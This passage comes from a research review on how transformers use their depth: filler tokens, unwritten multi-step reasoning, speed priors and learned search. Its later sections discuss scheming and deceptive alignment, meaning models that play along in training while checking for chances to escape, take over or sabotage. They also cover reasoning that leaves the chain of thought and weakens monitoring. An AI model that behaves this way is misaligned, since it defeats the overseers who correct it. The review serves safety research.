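Models also did better when they could recall the facts in parallel. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro always gave the correct sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76), which can be looked up independently. A harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Finding the element, lead, takes another look-up that depends on the sum, 82. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80 percent of the time with filler and 20 percent without. Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts.

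Hidden reasoning may have inflated the Gemini figures, because Google does not let users switch reasoning off. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but the service that relayed the replies might occasionally have left the reasoning out. Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the results at a bit less than 10 percent. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions supports that view, since with hidden reasoning it should have answered many of them correctly.

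### Room to work without more layers

Counting to 300 in the prompt helps even though it adds no layers. The model processes the numbers in the same forward pass as the question, and they add positions at which attention and the feed-forward blocks can work, as padding does in the proofs about transformers.

An earlier study, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), found the same effect on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 percent. Rows of dots, meaningless Latin text, and stating the problem five times worked about as well. On arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, stating the problem ten times raised accuracy from 46 to 60 percent. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from repetition.

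In a forward-only model, each word can draw only on earlier words, so repeating the problem lets the second copy draw on the whole of the first. Filler also helps, even though it contains nothing to reread, so at least part of the gain must come from the extra positions. A single pass still has the same number of layers, so these models must be using the extra positions to do useful parallel work that they cannot fit into the original ones. Greenblatt's results do not show whether the gain is confined to arithmetic.

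### Short answers against written steps

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, August 2026) compared short answers with written reasoning on five standard tests, using Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most tests allowed 32 tokens for short answers and 2,048 for written reasoning.

Written steps raised accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 54 to 68 percentage points. On two multiple-choice tests, which mostly require knowledge, the gain was at most 4.6 points. On a programming test, Qwen2.5-32B gained 23.2 points, but the 7B model lost 28.7, which Kurtulush could not explain.

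The results for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, show how the gap grows with the number of calculations. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Calculations in the solution | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 48 | 444 | 294 | 14 |
| Short answer | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| Written steps | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |

Accuracy drops sharply after three calculations, although the last column covers only 14 problems, of which the model got one right. Memorized answers do not explain the gap. When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems, Qwen2.5-32B's short-answer accuracy fell from 39.9 to 30.4 percent, but the benefit of writing out the steps remained just as large.

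However, even in the short-answer condition, a model with 32 tokens runs up to 32 forward passes, and it could use some of them for a brief calculation. The programming test allowed 256 tokens, enough to write a whole function. In the other condition, the model reads back its own steps and also does far more computation in total, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The multiple-choice results are hard to interpret because the models may have seen the questions in training, and because they scored up to 95 percent without written steps, which left little room for written steps to help. The breakdown of the programming results also contains an error. The short-answer scores for each difficulty level average about 16 percent, but the overall score is given as 62.2 percent.

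### The trend in 2026

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that language models manage sophisticated multi-step reasoning only with a chain of thought. By the end of that year, models were already getting better at reasoning without one. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated how long a good student would need for the problems that a model solves half the time without writing out any steps. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the student times.

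The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that AI systems are losing several properties that make monitoring possible. Its tests include a model newer than GPT-5.4. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work without written steps on problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. If AISI's scale is comparable to Greenblatt's, 40 minutes is well above the trend, since doubling every nine months from December 2025 would give only about seven minutes by September 2026.

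Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once, which might explain part of the jump. But an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that unwritten reasoning improves both with some architecture changes and with better prediction of text in pretraining. Astra's score alone cannot show how much each contributed. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the star-graph study, dates from March 2026, so a limit of seven steps may already be out of date.

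### What a correct answer leaves open

All these tests of large models check only the answers, which a model may have memorized rather than worked out. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 scored 80 to 90 percent without written steps on several well-known sets of competition problems, and did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A model that was solving the problems should have done worse on the hard ones, so it had probably memorized many answers. Random star graphs avoid this problem, but they are unlike most tasks people give models.

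A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model can't do a task, because the model might succeed with a better prompt. Adding three solved examples took GPT-5.4 from depth 5 to depth 7, and adding irrelevant numbers nearly doubled Opus 4's score on two-hop questions.

The number of steps in a problem can also differ from the number of operations a model carries out in sequence. The path-merging method that Saparov and colleagues found in small networks covers eight connections in three rounds. GPT-5.4 may have traced a seven-step arm one connection at a time, or it may have joined pieces of the arm in parallel. Telling which it did would require access to its activations.

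For closed models, outsiders usually don't know the number of layers or loops, so they can't tell whether a better score comes from more depth or from better use of the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking serial depth alongside tests of unwritten reasoning. A developer can calculate depth from the design before training, but can test for a new ability only once the model exists.

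## Whether the results show a preference for fast computation

There is little evidence that training favours fast computation. Trained transformers often learn fast parallel methods, but most of these results follow from the limited number of layers, and networks with layers to spare tend to spread their work over them. A task short enough to solve either quickly or slowly would distinguish a preference for speed from the effect of limited depth, but there is almost no direct evidence from such tasks.

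### What a speed prior charges for

A prior is a weighting over possible explanations before any data arrive. Solomonoff's prior, a standard one in the theory of prediction, considers every program that could have produced the data and gives a program p of length |p| bits the weight 2^(−|p|). Each extra bit halves the weight, and running time does not matter. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed an alternative in which programs also lose weight the longer they run. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, it gives a program that runs for t steps the weight

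2^(−2|p|) / t

A variant gives a program p of length |p| and running time t the weight 2^(−|p|) / t. Doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program's length. Strings that no program can compute within a million steps together receive at most a millionth of the total weight.

Here t counts the steps of a machine that does one thing at a time. For 100 swaps of the cups, such a machine needs 4,200 look-ups to run the associative scan and 100 to run the step-by-step method. The scan's penalty in the variant is therefore about 5.4 bits larger. Taken literally, a speed prior favours the step-by-step method. A prior that favoured shortcuts would have to measure time in rounds of parallel work, which in a transformer means layers.

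Ordinary training also does not penalize the use of more layers. Every token passes through all of them, so a 12-layer network that has the answer after layer 3 still runs layers 4 to 12, and its loss is the same as if it had needed all twelve. Since t is the same for every solution, dividing by it favors none of them. Any preference for finishing early would have to arise indirectly, for instance because shallow solutions are easier to find or need smaller weights.

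### What limited depth explains

People who say that transformers prefer fast computation may have any of these claims in mind:

- Limited depth rules out long step-by-step solutions.
- Among the solutions that fit, training prefers those that use fewer layers.
- Designers choose parallel architectures because they train faster.

Limited depth rules out some solutions. Apart from the permutation models, the best example is an experiment on multi-hop lookup in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024). Each network learned a mixture of problems with 0 to 16 hops, on sequences of 100 symbols. Taking one hop at a time requires one more layer than there are hops.

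| Layers | Most hops possible one at a time | Most hops learned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 16 |

Each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops the network could do, as in the proof, and the attention patterns matched the intermediate results that the proof's construction computes. The six-layer network could not have done 16 hops one at a time. It could have done three hops that way, but the same weights also had to handle 16, so the experiment cannot show which method training would produce if both were possible.

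The claim about designers is also well supported. Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence largely for speed, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu and colleagues) describes how the field moved from recurrent networks to transformers as hardware moved from CPUs to highly parallel GPUs. But designers act on this preference before training starts, and they care about training speed. Their preference doesn't show which solutions training produces among those a given transformer can represent.

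Only the remaining claim, that training prefers shallower solutions among those that fit, describes something like a speed prior in training itself.

### Eight steps in twelve layers

To test this claim, suppose a 12-layer network has to track cups through exactly eight instructions. Applying one instruction per layer takes eight layers, and a scan takes three. Both fit, and both give the right state at every position. A probe could tell them apart by the number of positions at which the correct state is ready:

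| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction per layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Scan | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

There are also intermediate possibilities, such as a scan that combines shorter stretches than it could and takes five or six layers.

The number of possible sequences affects how much of the task a network could memorize. With three cups and all six rearrangements as instructions, there are only about 1.7 million sequences, and a network might memorize a good part of them. With five objects and 120 rearrangements, there are about 4 × 10^16.

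The models of Li and colleagues come close to providing this test. Many had 12 layers, and the training loss covered the state after every instruction, so the first eight positions of each sequence formed an eight-step problem. The models appeared to use a scan there. But the same weights also had to produce the state after 100 instructions, which a 12-layer network cannot reach one instruction at a time. A network that has learned a scan for position 100 can also use it for positions 1 to 8, whereas it would have to learn a slower method for those positions separately.

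The five GPT-2 models that began with only 10 instructions came closer still to a test of this preference. The standard GPT-2 models have at least 12 layers, so the step-by-step method would have fit during this stage. Probing or patching the models at the end of it would have shown whether they preferred fast computation, but Li and colleagues don't report doing either at that point.

The S3 results are some evidence against a preference for the shallowest solution. None of the models learned the fixed-depth method, although it needs fewer layers than a scan of 100 instructions. That method is probably harder to learn, because the network must tell whether large counts are odd or even, but a strong preference for few layers should have produced it at least sometimes.

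### Networks with layers to spare

Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding network climbed one connection per layer when that was enough, and used stored pieces of path only when the goal was further away. It had the pieces by layer 4, where a probe could recover them with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of about 93 out of 100, but it did not use them on paths of up to four steps.

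Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that transformers may have a bias towards highly parallel strategies. Their results fit the narrower claim that this network used parallel computation when it ran out of layers. But this is a weak test of such a bias, because joining two pieces would have saved only about one layer on a four- or five-step path.

The networks in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* searched in parallel by merging paths, but their merges were often smaller than they could have been. The paper attributes this to spare layers. If training rewarded finishing in earlier layers, we would expect the largest possible merges even when there were layers to spare. The use of merging at all is harder to interpret, because a six-layer network needs it for lookaheads of 12 or 20, and the same weights also handled the easy cases.

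The looped network from the section on recurrence provides a further hint. When Liang and colleagues ran it for one loop per relation, it learned to apply one relation per loop, although combining relations in pairs would have taken far fewer loops. This result has other possible explanations. For example, the network's vectors may have been too narrow to combine two relations in advance, which requires storing their combined effect on every entity.

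### How language models use their depth

Large language models have many layers, and most of their training text does not contain long calculations, so they should have plenty of room to finish computing before the last layer. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied how Llama and Qwen models use their layers. In one experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, they skipped a layer while the model processed the earlier tokens of a text, then measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The same layers mattered a great deal for predicting the current token. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token and computes little that is reused later.

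Harder problems did not shift computation to later layers. The average layer number, weighted by each layer's influence on later computation, did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of hops in a question. The test used 20 examples at each level, so it could have missed a small effect.

They then trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the small model corresponded to the middle of the large one. The larger model seems to do much the same computation in smaller steps.

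This is evidence against a pressure to finish early. A model under such pressure would complete the shared part of the computation in about the same number of layers whatever its depth, and leave the rest idle. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports the same stretching in a more controlled setting. In transformers of different depths trained on the same artificial data, the pattern of change from layer to layer kept its shape and spread over all the available layers. Below a minimum depth, predictions would get worse.

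The weak effect of the layers in a language model's second half has a more mundane explanation than the model finishing its computation early. As layers add to a position's vector, the vector grows, and an addition of the same size changes its direction less. Later layers could compensate with larger weights, but weight decay discourages that. According to *DepthBench* (2026), models with different connections between layers show larger and less even changes across depth, which suggests that the standard design is at least partly responsible for the weak effect.

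The training data may also contribute. Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter models from scratch on mathematics problems, and in these models later steps of a calculation did use later layers. The effect was strongest in a design that reuses its layers, especially when the model was not trained to predict the text of the questions, which is unpredictable. This part of the study is based on only four examples.

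Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found more flexible use of depth with a cleaner task. They gave models short family stories, such as one in which Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, followed by a sentence to complete about how two of the people are related. The answer was always a single token, while Csordás and colleagues had averaged over whole answers. Curth and colleagues passed each layer's activations through the output layer to find where the right answer became readable. In several of the larger pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B, it became readable a few layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed no such difference.

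They also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories with up to 10 relations. When training could change all the weights, longer chains took more layers, most clearly in the larger models. Models trained this way did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, while models with only small adjustments to their attention weights kept their accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models had spread the task over all their layers and had none left for longer chains.

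An earlier answer on an easier story does not require a preference for speed, because a step-by-step method also finishes earlier on shorter chains, which have fewer steps.

### Simplicity, training signal and data

If training does not favour speed, a bias towards simple functions is one possible explanation for why networks learn the solutions they do. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) summarizes several versions of this idea. In some of the work it covers, transformers learned the shortest program in the language RASP that fits the data. Other work concerns their bias towards functions with low sensitivity, whose output rarely changes when one input symbol changes.

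Speed and simplicity can favour different solutions. These are three ways to track three cups through eight instructions:

| Method | Rounds | Cases to store |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction at a time | 8 | 36 |
| Scan | 3 | 36 |
| Table of all sequences | 1 | about 1.7 million |

The lookup table is the fastest and by far the longest to describe. A bundle of heuristics is similar, because it applies many narrow rules at once and each must be stored. Such bundles would rarely score well under Schmidhuber's speed prior, which counts running time only through its logarithm. In Filan and colleagues' variant, cutting 1,000 steps to one makes up for only about 10 extra bits of description. A network that learns hundreds of narrow rules where a short procedure would do fits neither a speed prior nor a preference for short descriptions.

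Parity can help distinguish a preference for fast computation from a preference for functions with low sensitivity. A one-layer transformer can compute it, but it is highly sensitive, since flipping any input bit changes the output. Small transformers often fail to learn parity, which suggests that low sensitivity matters more than speed.

A preference for simplicity could also produce shallow solutions, even without a preference for speed. In an ordinary transformer, a step-by-step solution to the eight-instruction task needs eight copies of its rule, one per layer, while a scan needs three. Weight decay penalizes every copy. So even if 12-layer networks always learned the scan, they might do so because it takes fewer weights.

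Weak training signals have a similar effect. If the network sees only the final answer, Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about star graphs applies. With ten candidate operations per stage, there are 100 million combinations for eight stages and 1,000 for three, so training would find the shallower solution first. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows how much a separate signal for each stage can help. In its idealized setting, once the first t layers are correct, a single update on the next stage's loss is very likely to make layer t + 1 correct too, so long computations can be learned one layer at a time.

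The order in which networks develop may also favor shallow solutions. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) measures the part of a transformer's computation that several layers produce only together. This part is weak at the start of training and grows during pretraining. In all 35 comparisons, removing it hurt predictions more than removing a random component of the same size. A network that begins by using its layers almost independently may find a shallow solution before it can find a deep one, and if the shallow one works, training puts little pressure on it to change.

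Data coverage is the best explanation for many of the heuristics that fail on unfamiliar inputs. Path-finding networks were far more reliable after training on balanced graphs than on naive ones, and the taxi models formed a much better map from random walks than from noisy shortest paths, although depth was the same in each comparison. Coverage can't explain whether a model learns a scan or a step-by-step method, because both give correct answers on all the data.

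### Training that does charge for time

Some training methods do put a price on computation. Adaptive Computation Time, which Graves introduced in 2016, lets a recurrent network decide how many updates to make before it answers, and adds a cost for each one:

total loss = prediction error + τ × number of updates

The designer chooses the computation penalty τ. PonderNet (2021) learns a probability of stopping after each step and penalizes departures from a preset distribution of stopping times. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) places both methods in a larger family that skips layers or stops early, and points out that accuracy alone cannot show that such a method saves computation or time. Researchers also have to measure the number of layers executed, the number of operations or the running time.

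A penalty on updates favors fast computation in a way that ordinary training does not. If the network then learns a faster method, that shows the effect of the penalty. Comparing the same network trained with and without the penalty would be more informative. If ordinary training already favored the fastest solution, adding a small penalty should change little.

Limiting the number of loops is a cruder way to save time. In *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage*, Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers with a fixed number of loops, then varied the number in a short final phase. A 200-million-parameter model that used two loops for the first 67 percent of training needed an estimated 45 percent less computation than one trained with varying loops throughout, and its average loss across different numbers of loops was within 0.5 percent of the other model's. A billion-parameter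 model that started with four loops saved 31 to 37 percent. So a model can spend most of its training under a tight limit and still learn to work at other depths. The results concern text prediction, so they do not show whether the limit changed the method the model learned.

Training a network with a random number of loops may put some pressure on it to compute quickly, because it sometimes has to answer after only a few. This might be why Liang and colleagues' second looped design, which was trained this way, sometimes advanced by two relations in one loop. This is only a guess, because the design also differed from the first in other ways.

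### An experiment that would decide

The deciding experiment would train many networks, at depths of 3, 8, 12 and 24 layers, only on sequences of exactly eight rearrangements of five objects. The correct state after every instruction would serve as a target, so that the slow method gets a training signal at each stage. Researchers would then use probes and prefix patching to find the layer at which the eighth state has been computed. If training favors shallow solutions, that should be about layer 3 at every depth. If networks spread the computation across the available layers, it should move later as layers are added.

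Two further experiments would separate a preference for speed from the other explanations. The first would train looped networks, which store their rule only once, so a scan would no longer save weights. If these networks still tended to learn the scan, the number of copies could not be the reason. The second would start training from a network that already solves the task one instruction per layer. Its loss is already close to zero, so the difficulty of discovering a scan from random weights would matter less. If continued training regularly turned the slow solution into a scan, something in training must favour the scan itself. If the slow solution remained, the result would be less conclusive, because there may be no easy path from one method to the other.

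None of this requires a large model. Li and colleagues have published their code and data, and the basic version would mostly need shorter sequences.

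## What the results say about learned search and learned goals

A preference for fast computation would matter for AI safety because it could limit how much a network can search. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches for weights that give a low loss. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the training objective.

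Suppose an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Searching for routes to doors and searching for routes to red objects earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that learned to search for red objects would skilfully find a route to one of them instead of to a door, while an agent with only a bundle of heuristics might get lost.

Even if networks of limited depth mostly learn shortcuts, they could still search and have goals of this kind, partly because some shortcuts are themselves a kind of search.

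### When search pays

Hubinger and colleagues expect search mainly where situations vary a lot. Training can either tune the network's response to each situation in advance or build a procedure that works out a response when the situation arises. They measure both kinds of work in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Suppose training has P bits to spend, N situations each need a completely different policy, and it costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of search. Each situation then gets a total of

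(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose each bit of search takes 1,000 bits to build. With N situations, it adds one bit in each situation but removes 1,000/N bits of tuning from each, so search gives a net gain only if there are more than 1,000 situations. This is a toy model, but it shows why tic-tac-toe, which simple rules can solve, gives little reason to search.

A preference for short descriptions can also favour search, because a general procedure for solving mazes takes fewer words than directions through one long maze. A time penalty has the opposite effect because it favours working out good heuristics in advance, during training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect time penalties to make mesa-optimizers less likely.

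*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) applies this to modern networks. Human programmers like search because it is short to write, even if it is slow to run. Training starts with a fixed amount of computation per answer and adjusts the weights to make the best use of it. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates can't go toward a better direct policy. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as random mazes. The Sokoban agent fits that exception because it faced many different levels.

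### Can the smallest circuit contain an unwanted optimizer?

Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an unwanted optimizer that solves the problem only as a means to its own ends. Christiano suspected not, because a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could skip that step and just predict. This argument is hard to prove because the extra reasoning may be too entangled with the useful computation for any efficient procedure to remove. Hubinger and colleagues later conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

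Replying to Christiano, Wei Dai pointed out that a minimal circuit for leaving many descendants would pursue food and allies directly rather than reason from that goal every time, and would keep doing so in an environment where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed that the intuition applies only to optimizers that treat the task as a means to something else.

There may be a counterexample even for those. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) considers tasks of the form "classify this image according to these training data" and assumes that the fastest way to solve them all is to train a model on the spot. The minimal circuit then contains a learning procedure. A fast learning procedure does not necessarily produce a fast model, so it could produce a deceptive one. One commenter objected that the fastest program would have good heuristics built in and would not need to learn.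 Hubinger answers that storing solutions eventually becomes less efficient than learning them as the number of tasks grows. This seems right for lookup tables but is less clear for clever heuristics.

Either way, the result would not apply directly to trained transformers, which are not minimal circuits. The path-finding networks made smaller merges than they could have, and language models spread their computation over the available layers. Christiano also thought the question mattered little in itself, since almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity.

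### What scheming costs

A model is scheming if it does well in training only so that it can keep a different goal and act on it later. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that ordinary training produces such models by default, partly because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, including very simple ones. But scheming models are slower, because a model that wants gold coins in the long run has to work out that it should do what training rewards for now, while a model that already has the training goal can skip that step.

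*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes three extra tasks for a schemer: deciding to play along, repeatedly checking whether the time has come to escape or take over, and, if it also sabotages people's work in the meantime, avoiding getting caught. The checking could take a lot of computation if people keep setting traps. For the first task alone, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers and up to 10,000 sequential steps. Ten steps of reasoning would take about 0.1 percent of its computation, while representing a more complicated goal, such as honesty, might take at most 0.0001 percent of its parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning time probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, but that both could be too small to matter.

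The estimate depends heavily on the network's design. In a 100-layer network where each step takes a whole layer, ten steps would use a tenth of the depth. If the network can do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or has layers to spare, it could need almost no extra depth. As Carlsmith notes, the network could also store the conclusion "do well in training" and look it up each time. Limited depth should therefore be a bigger obstacle to recognizing an unfamiliar trap than to following a stored policy of doing well in training.

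*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three idealized programs:

| Program | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: stores a good approximation of the training goal | medium | shortest |
| Simple schemer: stores a very simple goal and works out the training goal every time | shortest | longest |
| Fast schemer: stores both goals and checks whether it is still in training | longest | slightly longer than the honest program |

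The fast schemer does worse than the honest program on both measures. The simple schemer can do better than the honest program only if working out the training goal is penalized less than storing it. The post therefore recommends starting with little computation per answer and adding more only until the model can do the task.

Hubinger objects that pressure for speed makes models generalize badly. As networks get bigger, their errors on new data can fall, rise around the size at which they can only just fit the training data, and then fall again. The smallest network that fits the data is therefore about the worst choice. But the curve Hubinger shows comes from translation models that differ in width, the size of their internal representation. A narrower network does less total computation but takes just as many sequential steps, so this is weak evidence about limits on depth. The looped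 networks that tracked ball swaps are more relevant. They handled longer inputs much better than ordinary transformers, though they also benefited from shared weights.

### Is path-merging search?

Optimization is "notoriously difficult to define", as Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021), and search is not much easier. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, defines it by its input and output. A goal from a broad class goes in, and a plan for achieving it comes out. *Searching for Search* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, offers an even looser description. Path-merging, in which every node collects the set of nodes it can reach, meets some definitions but not others:

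| Definition of search | Does path-merging qualify? |
|---|---|
| Evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best (Vendrov) | No. The network does not build routes and score them in turn. |
| Looking through possible outputs for ones that score well on an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | Arguably. The network looks for a neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal. |
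| Turning any goal from a broad class into a plan (Wentworth) | Partly. It works on new graphs with new goals, but only for path-finding. |
| Narrowing a large space of candidates to one that meets some criteria (*Searching for Search*) | Yes, but an image classifier also narrows many possibilities to one answer. |

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes path-merging as search performed at every node in parallel. Vendrov's definition is closer to the usual AI textbook account of explicit search, but it may be too narrow for questions about safety. In path-merging, the sets are the same whatever the goal is, so changing the goal redirects the network without retraining. This flexibility is a large part of why a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective is worrying, and path-merging has it despite being shallow and parallel.

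Limited depth restricts how far ahead a network can search, but not how many options it can evaluate at once. If each turn in chess has 30 legal moves, there are 27,000 possible sequences of three moves. A wide enough network could evaluate them all in parallel, although nobody has shown that one does.

A failure to find search is also weak evidence that the network doesn't search. As *Searching for Search* points out, an experiment may test only whether a network represents candidates in a form that a linear probe can read. A chess network might search through threats that any good plan must deal with, without representing a complete plan.

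### Search across written tokens

A model that writes out its steps can search even if no single forward pass does. The small transformers that learned depth-first search worked this way, choosing one node per pass. A 2024 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare lists chain of thought as a search method, alongside generating several answers and keeping the best.

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019, before such models were common, that learned search is more likely in a system that can save intermediate results and return to them, because it has more time to compute. Evidence from single forward passes is therefore little help in determining whether a reasoning model searches over thousands of tokens. People can follow a written search by reading it, but only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

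In the 2022 talk, Hubinger suggested that chain of thought might also create some pressure for speed, if training favours the shortest text that solves each problem. A model would then have no reason to use extra steps for deception when a problem is easy. But on problems that need long reasoning anyway, deception might still be the easiest way to get a good score.

### Are heuristics safer?

A network made up of many heuristics may have no single objective to pursue in the wrong direction. Vendrov speculates that such networks could be more predictable than short programs that search, because short programs can behave erratically. One example is the rule that repeatedly halves a number n if it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd. It takes 10 steps to reach 1 from 26, but 111 steps from 27.

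The heuristics in trained networks have not been very predictable either. The taxi model trained on shortest paths coped badly with detours, and a Leela chess network undervalued an immediate checkmate. Errors like these are less likely than a misdirected search to produce a harmful plan, but they can still cause harm when people rely on the system.

Heuristics can also produce goal-directed behaviour. The "goal compass" in the taxi model trained on random walks steers it towards its destination, apparently without comparing routes. Vendrov allows for this too, since the argument against search does not rule out the kind of control a thermostat performs. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

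Pressure for speed could even make the goals of a mesa-optimizer worse. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network under a time penalty can save time by pursuing a convenient proxy. Humans, for example, avoid pain for its own sake. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce the chance of having them twenty years later. Proxies like avoiding pain work well until circumstances change, so a time penalty might produce fewer mesa-optimizers but give them objectives further from the intended one.

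### Many drives or one planner

According to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, human values are many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, and a "friendship shard" begins to form. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* explains why AI might develop in the same way, since developers often train it by reinforcement too. *Broad picture of human values* describes shards as heuristics attached to a model of the world and tries to reconcile them with a more unified account of what people want.

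The narrow rules in language models resemble shards in that particular inputs activate them, but a rule for sums ending in 5 is not a drive. Carlsmith suggests that if goals are jumbles of heuristics, models whose heuristics concern the task itself may outperform schemers, much as someone who loves stacking bricks may do it better than someone who only wants the pay. He gives this argument little weight.

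Wentworth expects general search to replace many specialized rules, mainly because one reusable procedure takes fewer parameters than many special ones. The remaining parameters can then vary freely, so more settings of the weights produce that solution, and training is more likely to find it. Heuristics can be general too. A planner can generate one by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives the straight-line distance to the exit, a useful guide for almost any start and exit. In a reply, Thane Ruthenis adds that agents in the real world constantly face situations they could not have memorized a response to.

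Vendrov disputed the point about parameters, arguing that training with weight decay favours small weights, not short descriptions. If most parameters were free to vary, it should also be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but Vendrov put the practical limit at a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that even half would be a lot of free parameters.

Evidence from training gives some support to both sides. Pythia-6.9B kept adding narrow arithmetic rules, while the small network trained on modular addition replaced memorized answers with a general method. Neither case involved goals, and modular addition has an unusually compact solution.

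Vendrov came to think learned search was substantially more likely after reading Wentworth's argument about generating heuristics. Wentworth also argued that planning a long trip means planning its parts, so a search procedure is more useful if it can call itself on smaller problems. Vendrov accepted this only for recurrent networks. An ordinary transformer would need a separate copy of the procedure for each layer that uses it, but a looped transformer would not. Astra is reportedly looped in part.
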